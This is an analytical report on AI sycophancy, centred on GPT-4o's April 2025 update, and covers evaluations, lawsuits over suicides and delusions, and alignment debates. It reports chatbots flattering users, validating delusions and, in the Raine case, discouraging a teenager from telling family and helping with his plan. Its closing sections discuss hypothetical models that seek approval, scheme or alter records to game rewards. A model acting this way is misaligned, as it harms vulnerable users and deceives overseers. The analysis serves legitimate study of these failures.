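The Reddit figure comes from a 4,000-post study described in Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel*. The researchers used readers' judgment as the standard, so a chatbot would count as sycophantic even if it had good reasons to disagree with the crowd. The Anthropic study has no such standard and relies on a classifier to assess each conversation.

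Measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on the choice of prompts. OpenAI looked for messages that could go wrong, while Anthropic used whatever its users happened to ask. The rates also depend on whether replies or conversations are counted. If each reply has a 1% chance of being sycophantic, about 10% of conversations with ten replies will contain at least one sycophantic reply. A model that is sycophantic in 9% of conversations could therefore be sycophantic in only about 1% of its replies.

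The last two rows show how much can depend on details, since the two teams tested the same model with different objections.

Comparisons are much more reliable when the same people give two models the same test, so the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, or between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, is better evidence than any single percentage. This also means that most of the evidence of progress comes from companies testing their own models.

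### What became of OpenAI's promises

The sycophancy evaluations are the easiest to confirm of the changes OpenAI promised in May 2025, because it reported the results of one for GPT-5 that August. OpenAI also kept its promise to improve its A/B tests, at least for that release, by measuring sycophancy in the model's responses to users in the test as well as whether they liked the model.

OpenAI's promise to test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec led to a public set of tests almost 11 months later. The work with mental health experts fits its promise to take deeply personal uses of ChatGPT more seriously.

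There is weaker evidence that OpenAI would now block a launch because of a model's personality. OpenAI published GPT-5's sycophancy scores without a pass mark, so readers can't tell what score would have stopped the release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that the model had to pass before employees could use it widely as a coding agent. When describing Astra's alignment results, the company emphasizes whether the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authority. OpenAI is evidently willing to hold a model back over its behavior, but this doesn't establish that it would do so over flattery.

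It is hard to judge whether OpenAI now publishes fuller release notes as a general practice. The October 2025 addendum is a good example of what it had promised, because it compares ChatGPT's default model from 15 August with the version launched on 3 October. The April update had no such comparison. It is unclear whether the opt-in "alpha" phase, which OpenAI had promised only for some cases, has become a regular part of its testing. Outsiders also cannot see whether staff would still give good metrics more weight than hands-on testing, as OpenAI admitted on 2 May 2025 it had done with the April update.

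### The October 2026 Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions run out. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

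*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI that could almost be about the April update. OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in the cases where people most need its abilities. It also warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but should leave the decision to them.

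OpenAI's stated target is closer to what a person would want on reflection than to what pleases them now. This target describes help better than a thumbs-up does, but it is much harder to observe, so any reward for it would need another proxy. Asking users later would not always work. In Anthropic's analysis of thumbs ratings, people who had adopted false beliefs still tended to rate those conversations well.

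The new Spec also has a section on how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. This could help a model give better advice, but it is also risky, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed inappropriately more often when they had a matching profile of the user.

Mowshowitz thinks the new document is similar in substance to the old one. He regrets that OpenAI removed passages about kindness and loving humanity as if they were matters of style. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case for sycophancy is a user who has thought carefully about a risky decision and wants support for it.

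## Case reports: users harmed, and users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, but other versions of GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. Some people became delusional or died after long conversations with the chatbot, and plaintiffs blame its design, including its agreeableness. Other users valued that agreeableness so much that they protested when OpenAI removed the model.

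### Crises and deaths

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT assured a young mother in Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension, and told a New York accountant that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

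These replies go well beyond praise for a bad business plan. The chatbot may also have introduced false beliefs as well as endorsed them. Only the full transcripts would show whether the user or the chatbot raised each idea first.

The true number of crises is probably higher than reporters counted, because they could count only the cases that came to their attention. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time, and did not search conversations for signs of distress.

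### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, he started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. In its last messages, it helped him with his plan.

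His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they claim that ChatGPT was defective and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn people of the danger. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but let them continue, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would examine whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

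OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in a court filing that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI also cites misuse of the product and limits on its liability.

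Much of what the two sides claim could be true at once. A chatbot that recommends help 100 times can still do harm in its other messages, and someone who has been at risk for years may be more easily harmed by a bad reply. But Adam's history also means he might have died without ChatGPT, and there is no way to know whether he would have.

Sycophancy may not have been the only fault. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, so a less flattering model with the same weakness might also have failed their son.

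### The other lawsuits

Seven more plaintiffs sued in November 2025. Five of the first eight suits concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and the other three concern delusions that the plaintiffs survived. In February 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate these eight suits and four newer ones, so that one court could handle the questions they share (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it.

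By 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families reply that OpenAI's design choices, such as favoring emotional intimacy over safety, are product defects.

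Sycophancy is more prominent in some suits than in others. One group of cases concerns a former tech worker named Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, which, if true, would be a dangerous form of sycophancy (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate's suit proceed alongside one that the mother's estate had brought in state court (Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, 2025). The Lebanese family in the Focal News report instead alleges that ChatGPT introduced their 15-year-old son to dark philosophical ideas unprompted, which is closer to leading a user than to agreeing with him.

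State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight others on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency.

### Which version was involved

In their request for coordination, the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that all eight original suits involve GPT-4o and harms that arose "in or after April 2025". A reader could easily conclude that the April update was responsible. The dates mostly point to other versions:

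| Person | Known dates | Model in ChatGPT at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | Used ChatGPT from September 2024, died 11 April 2025 | Successive GPT-4o versions, ending with the March version |
| Plaintiffs in the other seven original suits | Harm in or after April 2025 | GPT-4o, version not specified |
| Soelberg | Killings in August 2025 | Months after the April update's withdrawal |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | Suicidal messages from late March 2026, died in April 2026 | Not GPT-4o, which had left ChatGPT in February |

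Adam Raine cannot have used the April update, because he died 13 days before OpenAI began releasing it. The March version was available only for the last 15 days of his life. Any conversations he had about suicide earlier in March were with an older version, presumably the one from January.

The lawyers also say the suits involve "the same version" of ChatGPT, but they mean GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated repeatedly. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, blame ChatGPT as it was after its upgrade to GPT-4o. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, the plaintiffs' lawyers likewise treat GPT-4o as a whole as the defective product.

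The April update was live for less than one of the roughly 19 weeks between 27 March and GPT-5's release in early August. If the 50 crises reported in the Times had started evenly across that period, only about two would have started while the update was live, as a rough estimate.

The real number could be higher, since a more sycophantic model should cause more crises per day. The update could also have affected people after OpenAI withdrew it. If a user continued a conversation begun that weekend, the restored model's input would still have included the flattering replies.

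Users' memories don't help much in working out which version of GPT-4o behaved in which way. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, cite a Reddit user who remembered the April release as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable, which is nearly the reverse of what happened.

Most of the reported harm is therefore weaker evidence about the thumbs-up reward that OpenAI introduced in April than about the GPT-4o line, including the version that OpenAI restored. If employees' accounts are right, OpenAI had trained that line from the start on users' choices between pairs of answers, so learning from approval may still have contributed to the harm, though nobody has shown that it did in any individual case.

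### What cases cannot show without a base rate

Even exact dates would not establish how much harm GPT-4o caused, because some of its users would have had a crisis anyway. The worldwide suicide rate is close to 10 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 500 million users would have 50,000 suicides a year, or almost 1,000 a week, whatever chatbot they used. Some of those people would have confided in ChatGPT beforehand, so lawyers could find dozens of terrible transcripts even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide or prevented some.

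By the same arithmetic, case reports could fail to reveal a large harm. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 5%, it would cause 2,500 additional deaths a year, but the collected case reports would look much the same.

Case reports are better evidence of how harm can happen than of how often it does. When a chatbot tells a man that he has discovered a formula of national importance and he then contacts the authorities about it, the transcript connects the chatbot's claim to his action. But it doesn't show how many other people got similar replies and dismissed them.

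Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a larger study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in fall 2024. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't establish that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more.

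### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI published its own figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, quotes its estimate that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people. The Decoder reports that about 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm and about 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence, or roughly 1.2 million people each. OpenAI cautioned that the estimates are rough and the categories overlap.

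The estimates count people who showed signs of a problem, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just one healthy user in 2,000, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms, which is most of the estimated 560,000. The method could also miss people whose delusions sound reasonable in writing.

Altman wrote that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. At that rate, 40 to 120 million of ChatGPT's weekly users would be prone to it. Most of these users will never have a crisis, but constant validation is riskier for them than for other people.

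OpenAI drew its sample after it released GPT-5, so the figures don't describe ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. A comparable estimate for each version of GPT-4o would be more useful. OpenAI could also look for signs of distress in its A/B test of HH, though only a very large test would detect a difference. At a rate of 0.07%, a group of 100,000 users would include about 70 with signs of psychosis or mania, and a version that raised the rate by a tenth would add only seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

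Direct comparisons of the models are more informative. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 recognized mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice, but GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. The comparison suggests that some of GPT-4o's bad replies were avoidable, but it doesn't show how many people GPT-4o harmed.

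### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The new model was much less sycophantic on OpenAI's tests, but many users found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Paying customers objected so strongly that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o." The company restored the model for paying users only.

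OpenAI said in its post announcing the model's final retirement that these users had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" (OpenAI, 2026).

Some users described a deeper attachment. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes one who wrote that any model can say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Users also complained that the newer models' safeguards discouraged the relationships they had formed. Some tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o using the version OpenAI still offered to developers.

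Users who wanted GPT-4o back have a stronger case than the word "sycophancy" suggests. Noshin and colleagues cite a mental health practitioner on Reddit who argued that GPT-4o told people that getting this far was remarkable, or that asking for help had taken courage, and not just that they were wonderful. Another user compared its manner to "unconditional positive regard", which the psychotherapist Carl Rogers considered essential to therapy. Others credited the chatbot with helping them recognize abuse, manage a crisis or calm an autistic meltdown, and some said it had saved their lives.

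When somebody objected that ChatGPT had only flattered a woman going through a divorce, another user replied that outsiders didn't know what she had been through or what she needed. This is a serious argument, because encouraging her was not sycophancy if she needed encouragement and the facts gave no reason to challenge her. A critic who sees only that the chatbot agreed with her can't tell whether that was the case.

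Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that socially ostracized or neurodivergent people might benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also thought some users could grieve for GPT-4o much as they would for a friend. Removing the model therefore had drawbacks, even if keeping it did too.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The Times describes hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT each day, so 200,000 or more seems more likely.

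The 0.1% figure also understates the model's popularity among users who could choose it. If 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying customers and only they had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. That is still a small minority, and most of the other paying users had evidently moved on or never cared.

### What the forum study counted

To measure opinion more broadly, Noshin and colleagues searched Reddit's main ChatGPT forum for 73 terms related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts from July to December 2025, along with 140,416 comments. About 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy and 9.5% was negative. About 1.4% concerned addiction, and 8% custom instructions for making the chatbot less sycophantic.

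The researchers caution that these nearly tied shares are not true prevalence rates. They estimated them by matching words against lists, including a standard list of positive and negative words. This method could count a complaint that ChatGPT calls every question "beautiful" and "perfect" as praise, because it contains two positive words. The search terms could also bias the sample toward complaints, since people who like a warm reply are less likely to call it sycophantic. The forum's members are younger, more Western and more technical than the public.

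The study does show that a substantial number of people valued the behavior and could explain why. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing it entirely may be a mistake, and suggest that chatbots should be more or less agreeable depending on the situation. They would allow validation where it is fairly harmless and have the chatbot raise risks before answering questions about health or safety. This is sensible in principle, but the people they describe as benefiting most, those who are isolated or in distress, are also among those most at risk of dependence.

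### What both groups' approval can tell a company

Many people in the Times cases returned to ChatGPT every day for hours at a time, and presumably so did many of those who later protested. The company's figures for ratings and return visits could therefore be the same whether the model was harming ten out of a thousand devoted users or a hundred.

The protests are better evidence of benefit than a thumbs-up, because many of these users had tried both models and were judging months of using GPT-4o rather than a single answer. But experiments have found that people often mistake flattery for an honest opinion, and someone with a delusion may sincerely report that the chatbot has changed her life. To distinguish the users GPT-4o helped from those it harmed, a company would have to find out how they were doing, for instance whether they were sleeping, working and still seeing their friends.

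OpenAI responded to the protests partly by making its next models warmer. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company pursuing that goal would again have reason to favor whatever users liked, although a warmer model wouldn't necessarily give bad advice.

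Users' approval also may not reflect real benefits. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognize a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the feature. Most conversations involve no such risk, so this is unsurprising, but a company that judged the feature by users' preferences alone would have had no reason to keep it.

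## What outside analysts concluded about approval and helpfulness

Outside analysts mostly accepted OpenAI's account of how the April update came about, but they disagreed about what kind of failure it was and therefore how to prevent another. Some blamed the use of ratings as a reward, others blamed the commercial incentive to seek good ratings, and a third group saw a fairly ordinary engineering mistake. OpenAI itself attributed part of the problem to using the same ChatGPT personality for hundreds of millions of people.

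### Approval in place of help

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in May 2025 that a company that optimizes for thumbs ratings or A/B results will end up with an absurd amount of flattery. He expected the same method to fail wherever the typical user's result differs a lot from the average. Ratings fail in this way because each user gets one vote, however much she has at stake. Suppose a reply makes 99 out of 100 users better off by 1 point each, but encourages the last one to stop her medication, which leaves her 500 points worse off. The reply could earn 99 thumbs-up, even though it leaves users about 4 points worse off on average.

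He proposed using binary ratings only to assess a model, never to reward it. Ryan Lowe, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI before he left, was glad the company had published its longer explanation. But he thought any training on thumbs-up data was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

Shear considered users a worse source of reward than most because a model trained on their reactions learns whatever changes those reactions, and so learns to exploit users' weaknesses. A model trained on math problems may also learn to cheat on them, but he thought this does little damage.

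The training experiments support this explanation, but they don't show that companies should stop using ratings altogether. When Meta gave users' heart reactions a small weight, its chatbot's helpfulness fell only slightly. A company that ignored ratings would also lose useful complaints.

It isn't clear that the April update was less helpful overall. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, asks whether it might have been a far better assistant for most purposes but no good for personal reflection and debate. OpenAI's good evaluation results are consistent with that. If so, a company might keep user ratings in the reward for practical tasks such as coding and leave them out for personal advice. It would then need a reliable way to tell the two apart, which is hard when someone asks for help with a resignation letter.

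### Commercial incentives

Shear also thought the problem extended beyond OpenAI. In posts quoted in VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025), he called it "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls" and said the same thing was happening with Microsoft's Copilot. Georgetown Law starts from the companies' incentives. They want products that people enjoy, and making a chatbot agreeable is one way to achieve that. Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, likens sycophancy to interface designs that manipulate users into doing what suits the company.

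Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting gives this view some support. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told them that the company tracks how many users return and treats a high figure as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told them that training chatbots to keep people coming back was a known risk, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

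A company can end up with a sycophantic model without intending to. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that if a company keeps whichever updates don't hurt retention, it will keep real improvements, but also flattery, needless follow-up questions and a reluctance to say "I don't know". A user who gets that answer may try a competitor.

The post acknowledges that this selection pressure has been weak so far, because a test that accepts or rejects an update supplies only one bit of information. Picking one of five finalists supplies about 2.3 bits, while a million thumbs ratings used in training could supply up to a million bits. Selection can favor flattering candidates only if training has already produced some.

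Lambert thinks ChatGPT's sycophancy was a simple error that others mistook for malice. He reports that respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose and backed down only because of the reaction. Heavy use costs OpenAI money, and the people he talked to who train models' behavior at several labs told him they weren't thinking about retention at all.

Lambert may well be right about the staff who design rewards, but retention can still influence the product if their colleagues use it to choose which model to release, as they may have done with HH.

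"Inevitable" still seems too strong. OpenAI had the same incentives when it trained GPT-5, yet GPT-5 was much less sycophantic in OpenAI's tests. Flattery also isn't obviously the most profitable design. A commenter on *AI-induced psychosis: a shallow investigation* suggested that a chatbot could earn more by sending two users out for coffee together than by keeping them at their screens. More recently, TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reported that OpenAI was reducing "teaser-style" phrasing in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. A company interested only in engagement would presumably have kept that phrasing, although the models had somehow acquired it in the first place.

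Commercial incentives help explain why OpenAI trusted favorable test results over its own testers, but not why it got the mix of rewards wrong, since a nonprofit that wanted to please its users could have made the same mistake.

### An ordinary release failure

Some engineers found the story familiar. A team combined several changes, its tests didn't cover what broke, and it went back to the old version within days. Willison compared OpenAI's second post to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". Lambert estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before the release, nearly all of them favorable. He finds it impressive, in some ways, that such failures don't happen more often. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* uses the episode to illustrate that alignment means balancing agreeableness against other objectives, such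 as accuracy.

This describes the release decision well and leads to useful remedies, such as adding the missing test. But Lambert himself doesn't think better testing will be enough. He calls RLHF a "forever problem" because no benchmark defines a good personality. He expects the best models to be the ones that come closest to going too far.

The comparison with an outage has other weaknesses. Everybody notices when a website is down, and the damage mostly stops when it comes back. But a rollback doesn't undo a decision someone made on ChatGPT's advice, such as leaving her husband. The earlier version that OpenAI restored also seems to have been too flattering.

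Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* called the release extremely irresponsible given how many people use ChatGPT. In One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*, Ethan Mollick wrote that an update that seemed minor to the lab changed the behavior of a chatbot used by millions, and some users reacted as if a friend had started acting strangely. Software companies accept some bad releases because they can easily undo them, which is reasonable for a misplaced button but much less clearly so when a chatbot is advising people in distress.

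### Letting users choose

OpenAI had promised a choice of default personalities, and Jang hoped every user would eventually be able to shape ChatGPT, even into a critic that pushes back on poor ideas. "Not everyone wants a chatbot that agrees with them," she wrote, according to VentureBeat, "but they do want one that understands them." By November 2025 users could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

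There is a good case for this. People differ in how they like to be spoken to, and a company should not decide that a grieving user be addressed in the same tone as a programmer getting a code review. The protests over GPT-4o showed how much some people valued its manner. Lambert also sees a structural problem in optimizing one default model for everybody, made worse because many people at the labs use special prompts or model versions and rarely use the default that ordinary users get.

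But a choice of tone doesn't determine what the chatbot should say. A chatbot can kindly point out a flaw in someone's business plan, or bluntly call the same plan brilliant. A user who picks "friendly" has asked for kindness, but probably not for a false assessment.

Letting users choose a "candid" setting is also least useful to the people who most need it. Goedecke had advised people to get around ChatGPT's praise by telling it that somebody else wrote their work, which works for users who suspect flattery. But a man who believes he has discovered a formula of national importance has no reason to switch to "candid", because he thinks he is already getting a candid opinion.

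When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with more adjustable personalities, Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-5.1 follows custom instructions and glazes* that the executive announcing them had herself urged caution, since customization allows feedback loops. A user who likes agreement asks for more of it, and the chatbot then endorses that choice. He worried that OpenAI was presenting the safety problems as peculiar to GPT-4o when they were fundamental to its business. In February 2026, as users flooded a podcast's chat with messages about GPT-4o, Altman said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" (Fortune (2026)).

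### Cotra's three kinds of model

All these views concern how a company should train and sell a chatbot. Some analysts thought the incident also raised the broader question of whether an AI trained on human judgments acquires human values or only a close substitute that earns the same ratings.

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra compared an AI developer to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The applicants include saints, who want to look after the child's interests; sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term; and schemers, who have their own plans for the money. The child can judge them only by how they behave in a trial the child designs, which any competent adult can pass.

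In the analogy, the child is the developer, the trial is training, and the adults are models that training might produce. Cotra uses "sycophant" to mean a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, and flattery would be one of its milder methods. She imagines a model that is rewarded for making its clients money and learns to invest their money in Ponzi schemes, whose returns look excellent for a while. A biotechnology model rewarded for quick cures might secretly release pathogens that it already knows how to treat. People would sometimes discover and punish such tricks, but Cotra thought it very unclear whether the punishment would teach the model to stop or to hide them better.

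A model's behavior in training may not reveal which of the three types it is. In *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, a podcast interview, Cotra worries that all three will give the same output until someone deploys them in a setting where their differences matter. Writers on alignment have often worried more about schemers, as in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which borrows her analogy, but the GPT-4o episode in April 2025 drew attention to sycophants.

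### Human values as a small target

Cotra's worry is based on the fact that ratings measure only what a model does, and a model could do well-rated things for many reasons. It might want to help people, to be praised, or to produce text with some feature that happened to accompany praise during training. The motive people meant to reward is one of a great many, so if training doesn't particularly favor it, the model will probably end up with a different one.

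Cotra gives a toy example with made-up objects called thneebs. Every thneeb in the training pictures is red and has the same shape. Rules based on shape or color would both get a perfect score, so the score gives no advantage to the rule a person would have had in mind. Neural networks tend to learn the color rule.

However, counting the possibilities doesn't show how likely each one is. Most rules that fit a set of training pictures would fail on new ones, yet image classifiers usually work on new pictures. Training must therefore favor some rules over others, and the optimists and pessimists Cotra describes disagree about which. The optimists expect that a model rewarded for honest answers where people can check them will probably be honest where they can't. The pessimists think such a model would be an unnatural result of training. Cotra put significant weight on the pessimistic side but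 called her own view "fairly unstable".

The April update is a less direct test of this argument than it looks, because candid and flattering replies did not get the same score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 95 of 100 conversations the most helpful reply is also the best liked and scores 0.8. In the other five, the user is mistaken about something and would rather not hear it, so a candid reply scores 0.4 and a flattering one 0.9. A model that always gives the most helpful reply averages 0.78, and one that always gives the best-liked reply averages 0.805. Training on those ratings would favor the second model even if training had a strong natural tendency to produce helpful models.

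The thneeb problem arises when the scores are tied. In April, by OpenAI's account, the reward had instead come to favor the wrong behavior, and the model did what it was rewarded for. That is worrying for anyone who writes rewards, but it is little evidence of which goals training finds when the reward is right.

Still, the incident gives some support to the pessimists' view that human values are a small target. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery and ran several kinds of tests, yet the model's behavior moved a long way toward seeking approval, and the change scored well on the company's metrics. Adler told Goldman that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it", and that aligning a model to precise values is extremely hard. If human values were a large target, a small error in the reward should usually have produced tolerable behavior.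 But nobody outside OpenAI knows how large the error was, so the incident can't show how large the target is.

The primary reward, which OpenAI believed had restrained sycophancy, probably came from human judgments too. If so, human judgments both encouraged and restrained sycophancy, which fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers rewarded truthfulness as well as agreement. AI judges may have faults of their own. A timeline in *On ChatGPT psychosis and LLM sycophancy* includes an October 2023 remark by the pseudonymous writer Janus, who thought that RLHF made models sycophantic while AI feedback gave them a sense of moral superiority.

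Enough people saw the fault almost at once to force a rollback, which supports the optimists, but many others did not see it. Transformer found it concerning that lots of users seemed to like the sycophancy. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, reported anecdotally that after the update, strangers sent him at least ten times as many universal theories of intelligence and consciousness as before. The people who sent them presumably did not think ChatGPT had been flattering them.

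The last point in the optimists' favor is that training against sycophancy worked, since GPT-5 showed far less of it than GPT-4o. This is real progress on the behavior, but it doesn't show that retraining could have repaired the April update, because OpenAI withdrew that model instead of retraining it. Cotra would also expect lower scores both from a model that had stopped flattering people and from one that had begun to flatter them more subtly.

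### A faulty reward or an acquired goal

Two faults can produce a flattering chatbot. One is a badly specified reward that scores flattery higher, so the model learns to flatter. The other is that the model has acquired approval as a goal. It represents approval as something to bring about, and chooses its words because it expects them to win approval.

A bad reward may teach a model only a habit of opening replies with praise, and a model may learn the wrong goal even when the reward is perfectly good, as in the thneeb case. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) therefore discusses misspecified rewards separately from the goals a model represents internally. It connects power-seeking to wrong goals that extend across many situations.

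Discussions of the April 2025 episode often conflate sycophantic behavior with a motive. Georgetown Law, for example, defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues approval. Cotra used that wording to describe a motive, but the screenshots from April show only how the model behaved.

Experiments could distinguish a habit from a goal, at least in principle:

| Situation | A habit of flattering | Approval as a goal |
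|---|---|---|
| The user dislikes praise and says so | May go on praising | Stops, since praise now costs approval |
| The model has good reason to believe nobody will judge the answer | Flatters as usual | Has less reason to flatter |
| The model finds a new way to raise its rating, such as altering the record | Shows no interest | Tries it |

The limited evidence from April suggests that GPT-4o's flattery was more like a habit than an attempt to win approval. One X user quoted by VentureBeat complained that the update was ignoring custom instructions, and many people were annoyed by the constant praise. A model that was good at seeking approval would have toned it down for them. A comparison of chatbots in Mowshowitz's *AI Craziness Notes* includes the remark that GPT-4o "reinforces anything at all", which also sounds indiscriminate. But this evidence is weak, because a model might want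 approval and be bad at getting it.

The simulated experiments are closer to the second column, because their chatbots learned to distinguish susceptible users from others and treat them differently. But that behavior could still be a more complicated habit, in which certain cues in the text trigger encouragement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make a stronger claim. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that chatbots readily agree that they shouldn't drive people into psychosis, but some fed people's delusions anyway. It concludes that the AI knows better and doesn't care. On this view, the chatbots had the information they needed, so something other than their developers' intentions was steering them.

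The observation rules out the possibility that the model had never learned the rule, but it doesn't identify what caused the behavior. Answering a question about ethics and continuing a long, intimate conversation are different tasks, and training may have taught the model to do the first well and the second badly. A model can break a rule it has learned without having a hidden goal, just as a person who knows the safety rules can text while driving without wanting to crash.

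Mowshowitz raised a possibility between the two, that enough reward for flattery might give a model a general drive to please that would be very hard to train out. Nobody has tested this on the April update. If OpenAI kept a copy, it could put the model in situations like those in the table and compare it with the March version. For now, the incident is good evidence that the reward was faulty, but it doesn't show whether the model had acquired approval as a goal.

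### Flattery that users do not notice

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, thought the quick reversal had wrongly reassured people. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, he wrote that people were talking about sycophancy that week because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected AI to soon become capable of skillful sycophancy, which is harder to detect.

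In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the author is quite positive about the alignment of current models but still very worried about future ones. The author argues that alignment would be at the easy end of the difficulty scale if it only required training away faults that developers can easily detect and measure. By that standard, the April incident was an easy case that OpenAI failed at first and then handled, so it provides little information about hard ones.

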